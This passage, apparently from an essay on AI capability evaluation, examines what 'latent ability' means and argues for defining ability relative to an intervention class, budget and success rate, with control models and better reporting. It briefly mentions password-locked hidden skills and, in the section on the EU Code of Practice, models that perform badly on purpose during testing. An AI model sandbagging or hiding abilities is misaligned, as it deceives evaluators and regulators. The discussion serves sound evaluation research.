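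Other kinds of help need no such suggestion. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning before answering can help models recall facts they otherwise couldn't, even when the question involves no complicated steps. The extra tokens allow more computation regardless of their content, and the model may also write down related facts that lead it to the answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of 13 models, reports that such reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models had encoded but could not state directly.

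Reinforcement learning can also make recall reliable. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) concludes that it does so without adding knowledge, but only if the model already gives the correct answer occasionally. So if a fact never appears in 1,000 short answers, reinforcement learning on short answers might fail to recover it, even though the model could easily recall it by reasoning first. Whether the fact is "latent", meaning recoverable, depends on which method one tries.

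### Abilities in a random network

An experiment with untrained networks shows how broad a disposition "under some trigger" can be. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) gave small transformers random weights and froze the middle layers. They trained only the input layer, which turns tokens and their positions into vectors, and the output layer, which turns the final vectors into scores for the next token.

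Across different random starting weights, networks with two middle layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers consistently reached 100 per cent on four tasks: adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 199, finding the value that followed a marker earlier in a sequence, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether brackets balance. Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random network could already do the tasks and only needed the right encoding of inputs and outputs. If a new encoding counts as a trigger, nearly every large enough random network has a latent ability to add.

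However, the encoding did a good part of the work. For the remainder task, training arranged the numbers in circles, so that each number corresponded to an angle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Once the numbers are on a circle, the middle layers have to supply little more than the products on the right. The input and output layers for 199 numbers contain about 400,000 trained weights, compared with the 13 that Morris and colleagues trained. The random network is therefore disposed to add if we allow a very generous choice of trigger, but it is far from having the skill if we measure distance by how much must be changed.

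The middle layers still mattered. With vectors of only 16 numbers, a random network scored 1.3 per cent on the remainder task, while a fully trained one of the same size scored 97.2 per cent. With only its output layer trained, the large random network scored 48 per cent on the training sums and 0.4 per cent on new ones.

Random layers also have limits. In a test of memorising the values assigned to arbitrary pairs of numbers, a random network learned 4.5 per cent of them and a fully trained one learned 80.5 per cent. Zhong and Andreas found that random networks do best on computations that need few dimensions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' control with random weights suggests that school mathematics is well beyond such networks.

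### What frozen weights leave open

These cases support an argument that "latent ability" does not name one thing:

1. A frozen checkpoint has a definite success rate under every fully specified intervention. Interventions include prompts, sampling methods, probes, and training runs with fixed data and random numbers.
2. To say that it has a latent ability is to say that it fails without help but would succeed under some intervention of the right sort.
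3. Different views about the right sort give different answers for the same checkpoint.
4. Neither the weights nor the full list of success rates determines which sort is right.
5. The weights therefore don't settle whether the model has "the" latent ability until someone specifies the interventions that count.

Nobody can collect more than a tiny part of the list in the first premise for the girl with the shapes, so two psychologists who disagree about her latent ability can always blame missing evidence. Two researchers studying a checkpoint could in principle have the whole list and still disagree, which suggests that at least part of their disagreement is about what "latent ability" means.

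The third premise has the most direct support. Gemma can identify who makes the B58 if a probe is allowed, but not if it has to produce the answer in a short reply. A random network can add if a trained encoding is allowed, but not if the encoding must stay fixed. Someone who thinks "latent ability" has a single meaning would do better to reject the fourth premise instead.

#### The case for a single ability

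A glass's structure explains why it breaks when someone hits it, drops it or steps on it. The philosopher David Armstrong identified a disposition with its causal basis, so on his view fragility is this structure. A latent ability could likewise be a mechanism in the weights. A password, a few demonstrations and reinforcement learning can all bring back the same locked skill, and the best explanation is that the mechanism was already there. It would be there regardless of which triggers anyone listed.

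People who test models often distinguish having a capability from successfully showing it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) calls the first *competence* and the second *performance*. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a possible way to measure competence. Evaluators infer a model's level on several underlying abilities from its behaviour, rate how much of each ability a new task demands, and predict whether the model will succeed. If the same few levels predicted success on new tasks and under many kinds of help, it would be reasonable to treat them as measuring something real in the model.

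A researcher could also test this view by disabling the suspected mechanism. If every kind of help stops working at once, that is strong evidence that they all relied on it.

#### The case against

Lewis points out that Armstrong's view has a drawback, because it makes fragility a different property in different things. Two checkpoints might add by different mechanisms, and "the latent ability to add" would then name a different property in each. Elizabeth Prior and her colleagues instead identify a disposition with the property of having *some* suitable causal basis. Fragile things then do share one property, but a basis is suitable because it produces the right response to the right stimulus, so someone still has to specify which triggers count for a latent ability. Lewis stays neutral in his analysis but says he would side with Prior if he had to choose.

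Finding a mechanism doesn't always identify an ability either. The same kind of random layers can take part in adding, looking up values and checking brackets, so we can't tell from those layers alone which of these abilities the network has.

Different kinds of help also give conflicting results more often than the glass example suggests. Steering failed on Hofstätter and colleagues' hidden skills, where prompts worked, but it succeeded on Jang and colleagues' capitals, where more training failed. On EZStance, the questions that looked hardest without examples tended to gain the most from them. We would not expect this pattern from a single underlying level of ability without further assumptions about how each kind of help works.

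The case against a stable meaning is stronger for "latent ability" in general, but the phrase can still pick out a single ability in particular cases. It can reasonably name a mechanism if several kinds of help recover a skill, none of them contains the skill, and disabling that mechanism stops them all from working. By contrast, two people could accept every score that Gekhman and colleagues report and still disagree about whether Gemma knows who makes the Volvo B58, because one counts recognising the answer as knowing it and the other doesn't.

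## Defining ability by the kind of intervention allowed

Two people who disagree about whether Gemma knows who makes the Volvo B58 could settle most of their argument by saying what help they have in mind. One allows a probe and the other doesn't. If the definition of an ability included the permitted help, both could state their view without contradicting the other:

*A model can do a task, relative to an intervention class, a budget and a success rate, if some permitted intervention within the budget, chosen without the test answers, makes the model succeed at that rate on fresh cases.*

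An *intervention class* is a family of permitted kinds of help, such as prompts or fine-tuning on solved examples. The *budget* limits the cost of the help, which a tester can measure in tokens, examples, changed parameters, computation or attempts. With C for the class, B for the budget, s for the success rate and w for the weights, the condition is that some intervention i in C has

cost(i) ≤ B and p(correct | x, i, w) ≥ s

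where x is a random new problem of the relevant kind.

The rule about test answers excludes help like "output 57", even if a program computes the number. A tester can enforce the rule by finalizing the help before seeing the problems, or by counting the program as part of the system under test.

Testing on new cases matters because testers usually try many interventions and keep the best. Suppose a model solves half of all problems, and twenty prompts have no effect on its score. If the tester tries each prompt on its own set of 100 problems, the best of the twenty will score about 59 per cent on average, by luck. That prompt's expected score on new problems is still 50 per cent.

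### What follows from the definition

Widening the class of permitted interventions never removes an ability, because the intervention that worked is still available. Raising the budget or lowering the required success rate never removes one either. Some prompts make models worse, but the definition only requires that one permitted intervention works. Doing nothing normally counts as a permitted intervention that uses none of the budget, so a model keeps its unaided abilities even if the class includes interventions that make it perform worse.

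The tester's results can still get worse as the class grows, because a larger class takes longer to search. If she finds nothing that works, she can usually report only how far she searched.

Anyone setting the budget also has to specify whether it covers the search for the intervention. Morris and colleagues' Qwen model could reach 91 per cent on GSM8K within a budget of 26 bytes, but their experiment doesn't show that it could do so within a budget of 1,000 training attempts.

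With an unlimited budget for changing weights, the definition stops distinguishing between models. Let w be the weights of any checkpoint, and v the weights of a model with the same architecture that can do the task. The tester can add v − w to w, which gives

w + (v − w) = v

If an intervention can set the weights to any values, every checkpoint with a given architecture, including one with random weights, has every ability that any of them could have. Fine-tuning on unlimited examples comes close to this in practice, except on tasks that the architecture can't learn. Unlimited prompting is much less powerful, because an untrained network can't make use of a textbook in its context. "It could do this with enough fine-tuning" is true of almost any model and almost any task, so the statement is informative only if it specifies how much fine-tuning is allowed.

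### Why the test needs a control model

Suppose a tester gives a pre-trained model and an untrained network of the same size the same help with rows of shapes. The scores are invented:

| Help | Pre-trained model | Untrained network | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 0% | 8 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 55% | 0% | 55 |
| Fine-tuning on ten examples | 82% | 0% | 82 |
| Fine-tuning on ten thousand examples | 95% | 95% | 0 |

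If the required success rate is 80 per cent, the pre-trained model can solve the rows relative to fine-tuning on ten examples, but not relative to five examples in the prompt. If the required rate is 50 per cent, five examples in the prompt are enough.

With ten thousand examples, the untrained network scores 95 per cent, the same as the pre-trained model. That many examples are therefore enough to build the whole ability from nothing, so the bottom row is not evidence of how much of the ability the pre-trained model already had. The results with ten examples, however, suggest that it had a large head start.

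An untrained network is a weak control, however, because it can't read. The gap of 82 points might come from the pre-trained model's general knowledge of text and patterns rather than a skill specific to these puzzles. A better control would be a model trained on the same text with all such puzzles removed. If it scored 79 per cent after fine-tuning on ten examples, general knowledge and those examples would be nearly enough, and the fine-tuning would have built most of the skill. If it scored 5 per cent, the original model probably had the skill already. Training such a control takes a lot of compute for a large model. Experimenters can instead teach one copy of the model a related skill, as in the multiplication experiment, which takes less.

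Giving every model the same help can also change how the models compare. Researchers have reported *emergent* abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) fine-tuned each model on the same task data before testing it, and the sudden jumps in performance largely vanished. The size at which models seem to acquire an ability therefore depends on how much help the tester allows.

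### Whether the classes form one ladder

In the invented table, the pre-trained model does better with each row, but this doesn't mean that each kind of help includes the ones before it. A model can sometimes do things with material in its context that it can't do after fine-tuning on the same material, and the reverse is also true. Experiments that compare the two directly have found advantages on both sides.

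In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned a model, mainly Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, on invented facts or put the facts in its context. One such fact was that "femp are more dangerous than glon", and they tested whether the model preferred the statement that glon are less dangerous than femp to the statement that glon are more dangerous.

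Having the facts in the context helped more than fine-tuning with this kind of reversal. The difference was largest for fictional celebrities, where the training text gave a name followed by a description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was nearly perfect with all the facts in its context, but its accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning because it always preferred other celebrities' names, which had appeared as answers during training.

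The context also helped more than fine-tuning with syllogisms, such as inferring that all troff are yomp from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Fine-tuning still did better than chance, perhaps because some valid conclusions match simple associations between words.

The largest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Putting the facts in the context again worked better than fine-tuning on reversals and syllogisms, although fine-tuning now did better than chance on reversals, probably because related facts supported the same conclusions. For some categories, the text gave only the broader category they belonged to, and the model had to infer everything else. Putting the facts in the context barely helped with these.

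Lampinen and colleagues then prompted a model to write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the facts, and added this text to the training data. Fine-tuning then worked much better, and in many cases outperformed in-context learning. The added text contained only what followed from the original facts. So if ability is defined as what a model can do after fine-tuning, whether the model can reverse facts depends on whether the tester may rewrite the training data first.

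These experiments tested few models, and the nonsense words may have impaired in-context learning. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the model did worse with the facts in its context.

Fine-tuning does better on another kind of task. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 models artificial languages whose strings follow a grammar. They tested whether each model gave correct strings a higher probability than strings with one mistake. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. With at most 32 strings in the context, the most that all the models could fit, each model family averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. Most models also scored higher with fine-tuning when both methods used the same number of strings.

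This advantage disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues changed the rules of the grammar between training and testing. The two methods then did about equally well, and both worked only for the smallest change. In-context learning was also more sensitive to which tokens made up the strings, and it did worst with tokens that were rare in the model's original training.

A tester can always create nested levels by combining classes of intervention, for example by allowing only prompts at the first level and either prompts or fine-tuning at the second. But she could equally well have started with fine-tuning, so an ability that first appears at the second level is not necessarily harder to bring out than one that appears at the first.

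#### What agreement between classes would show

If very different kinds of help led a model to solve mostly the same problems, this would be evidence of a single underlying ability. Suppose a model fails 100 problems unaided, then solves 40 of them with examples in the prompt and 40 after fine-tuning. If the two sets of successes were independent, they would share about 16 problems. An overlap of 36 would suggest a common cause.

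The common cause might be that some problems are easier than others. The tester could check by giving a control model the same help. If the control model solved the same 36 problems, their difficulty would explain the overlap, and the tester would not need to assume a latent ability in the first model.

Current evidence shows partial agreement between giving a model examples and fine-tuning it. Cui and Sachan found that questions their models couldn't solve with examples were also hard to learn by fine-tuning, though their method may partly explain this. Ghosh and colleagues measured which strings were hard for a model to predict after each kind of help. The two sets of results were positively correlated, with coefficients below 0.8, but the correlation tended to weaken as the number of examples grew. If examples and fine-tuning uncovered the same ability, one might expect their results to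 agree more as the model became more proficient.

Model rankings agree more from task to task when every model gets the same kind of help. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 tests, first as they were and then after fine-tuning each model for each test. For a typical pair of tests, about 76 per cent of pairs of models came in the same order on both without fine-tuning, and about 88 per cent did with it. Fine-tuning also raised the share of variation in scores explained by a single statistical factor from 70 to 86 per cent.

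Zhang and colleagues call what they measure "model potential". For models without instruction tuning, the ranking after fine-tuning closely matched how well they had predicted ordinary text beforehand, so fine-tuning doesn't seem to create the potential. But potential also correlated with the amount of computation used in a model's original training, and the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion weights. It may mostly reflect that larger, better-trained models learn everything more easily. That would be a real property of a model, but a much more general one than a latent ability to do a particular task.

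### A measure that already includes the help

Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, measure ability relative to a specific kind of help. They tested 12 models that read images as well as text on ten complex tasks, which they had split into 46 smaller ones. To put events in order from photographs, for instance, a model may first have to work out where the camera was. For a task X whose earlier steps are in state a, they define *causal capability* as

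P(the model solves X | do(earlier steps in state a))

The notation do(…) comes from causal inference and marks something the experimenter sets rather than observes. Here the experimenter can add to the prompt correct answers to the earlier steps, wrong answers, or nothing, so each task that depends on earlier steps has three scores.

On tasks that needed reasoning, the models averaged 41 per cent unaided and 72 per cent when given correct answers to the earlier steps. Many apparent failures of reasoning were therefore failures to see or locate something. Correct answers helped much less on tasks about space and time, where about three-quarters of the errors remained.

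Even wrong answers to the earlier steps improved the reasoning scores of 10 of the 12 models. The wrong answers may have helped by showing which steps to consider. A tester who tried only correct answers would have attributed all of the improvement to the information in those answers.

Supplying the single most useful answer achieved 84 per cent of the gain from supplying all of them. That answer was rarely for the step on which the model did worst, so a tester who helped only with the weakest step would usually miss most of the possible gain.

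Hu and colleagues use "intrinsic capability" for a model's score when the prompt supplies correct answers to part of the task, but this score depends on how they divide the task. For example, when a model has to add up the dice in a photograph, the score measures addition if the prompt gives the number on each die, but also measures reading the dice if the prompt gives only their positions. Neither score is more intrinsic to the model. The supplied answers also differ from question to question and contain part of the solution, so this kind of help forms its own intervention class. Giving a weak control model the same answers would show how much of the task they leave undone.

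### Whether this gives up on ability itself

A critic could object that the relative definition replaces ability with a list of test results, when people want to know what the model can do and not only what it does under various conditions.

Solubility works the same way. Table salt dissolves easily in water and hardly at all in cooking oil, so whether it is soluble depends on the solvent. Solubility is still a real property of salt, and salt's crystal structure helps explain both results. When people call salt soluble without naming a solvent, they mean water. Similarly, "the model can add" can be shorthand for what it does with a plain question or an ordinary prompt, as long as everyone understands the conditions.

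The comparison with dissolving salt fails in one respect. Ten thousand solved examples can supply the entire skill being tested, whereas water adds no salt. A test that uses such examples therefore needs the untrained network as a control, while a test of whether salt dissolves needs no equivalent.

The critic might instead propose a statistical definition of ability as such. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of a capability only if the evaluator has a theory of what that capability is. In one of the theories they discuss, a model's score on a question is

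θ + s + r + g + random error

where θ is the model's underlying capability on that question, s is the effect of the wording, r the effect of settings such as the sampling method, and g the effect of the surrounding context. The critic could say that θ is the ability itself, while a hint only changes g.

This works only if θ can be separated from the other terms. For wording, Jo and Wilson assume that the effects average out to zero over all the natural ways of phrasing a question. There is no equally natural collection of all the kinds of help a model might get. If a model scores 10 per cent with plain prompts and 60 per cent with solved examples, its average is 35 per cent over an equal mixture and 15 per cent if nine prompts in ten are plain. The evaluator must choose the mixture, so this definition of ability also depends on the help. Jo and Wilson don't think any one theory is best, and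 they offer an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators can state and justify their assumptions.

### Choosing the class to get a particular answer

If ability depends on the intervention class, a tester can pick the class that gives the answer she wants. A company could advertise the invented model's score of 95 per cent after fine-tuning on ten thousand examples, then cite its unaided score of 8 per cent when a regulator asks whether the model is dangerous, and both figures would be accurate.

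The definition can't prevent this, but it requires the company to state its choice. Testers can make a convenient choice harder by committing to the class before they see any results, and by specifying the kind and amount of help instead of its exact content. "Five examples drawn at random from this collection" leaves less room for manipulation than five hand-picked examples. Testers can also give every model in a comparison, including the control, the same help.

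*Leaderboard Incentives* gives a theoretical argument for giving every model the same help before testing. It treats public rankings as a game in which each developer decides how to prepare its model for the test, and proves that current benchmarks can lead to games with no Nash equilibrium. In such a game, whatever the developers choose, at least one of them could do better by changing its choice. If the organisers fine-tune every model in the same way before testing, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality.

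Organisers still have to choose the training data, and their choice could favour some models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to prepare models by reinforcement learning without a separate training set. This method made the rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, much more consistent, as fine-tuning on examples had done in earlier work.

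The purpose of a test should usually determine which interventions it allows. A teacher whose pupils will type questions into a chatbot needs to know what the model does with ordinary prompts. A company that plans to publish a model's weights needs to know what strangers could achieve by fine-tuning it.

### Costs that don't convert

The invented table lists its rows in order of increasing help, but it is not obvious that fine-tuning on ten examples takes more computation than putting five in the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues gave both methods the same examples, but they note that matching the computation is difficult because fine-tuning needs a lot of it during training, while in-context learning needs a lot every time someone uses the model.

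Suppose each example is 200 tokens long. Five examples in the prompt add 1,000 tokens to every question. Fine-tuning on ten examples, with five passes through them, processes 10,000 tokens once. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so the fine-tuning is equivalent to reading about 30,000 tokens. Fine-tuning therefore takes less computation than prompting if there are more than about 30 questions.

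Other resources are even harder to compare. For example, there is no obvious way to convert bits of EDL into tokens in a prompt. Interventions also differ in the expertise they require. Anyone can write "check each feature in turn", but ten good solutions to problems in an obscure branch of chemistry would have to come from an expert. The cipher key is very short, but a tester who doesn't know it can't supply it. A full description of a class should therefore include what the helper knows.

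The relative definition can set a separate limit on each resource, such as 1,000 tokens per question, ten examples and two hours of an expert's time, so it doesn't need a common unit. One intervention is then clearly smaller than another only if it uses no more of any resource and less of at least one. Many pairs will have no clear order, so testers can report the smallest combinations that work and let readers weigh the resources themselves. Readers will rank these combinations differently depending on, for example, whether they have better access to computers or to chemists.

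*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) also allows the budget to be a list of resources and shows why comparisons between models must state the budget. In one example, a system has to say whether two bits differ. An old system sees only one bit and always answers "no", so it is right half the time. A new system sees both bits and could in principle always be right, but the only rule it can run within the budget is always wrong. Raising the budget can't remove an ability from either system, but it can change which one performs better.

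### Rules and reporting

Regulators also have to choose a class of interventions. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for models that pose systemic risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act.

Companies that sign this chapter agree to test their models with state-of-the-art *elicitation*, which means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. This can include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools and extra computation. The aim is to avoid underestimating a model, including one that performs badly on purpose. Testers must at least match what the relevant malicious users could realistically do, as well as the tools and surrounding software people are likely to use with the model.

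The Code therefore makes the class depend on who might use the model, without setting a fixed number of tokens or examples. If the invented model's skill were dangerous and attackers could obtain ten solved examples, the testers would have to consider its score of 82 per cent. But attackers who already had ten thousand examples could get 95 per cent from an untrained network, so this model would add little to the danger.

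Readers can interpret such results only if the testers report what they did. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* recommends identifying the exact system, including whether it is a fine-tuned version, and describing its settings, tools and limits on tokens or queries. For the invented model, testers might report that a named checkpoint, fine-tuned on ten randomly chosen examples and given no tools, solved 82 per cent of 2,000 new rows (with a 95 per cent interval of 80 to 84 per cent). They might add that an untrained network with the same fine-tuning solved none.

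Few published studies give this much detail. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, an audit first released in May and revised in September, identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They obtained the full text of 4,766 and used a language model to extract the details, so some of the counts may be slightly off:

| Detail | Share of relevant full texts that report it |
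|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.18% |

The share of papers that report every applicable setting rose from 0.60 per cent for those published in 2023 to 3.00 per cent for those published in 2026. None of the 705 education papers in this part of the audit did so.

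Missing details don't make a result wrong, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests. But they estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general instead of about the models tested. If a model fails a diagnosis test with its reasoning mode off and no tools, a reader of such an abstract could easily conclude that AI can't diagnose patients.
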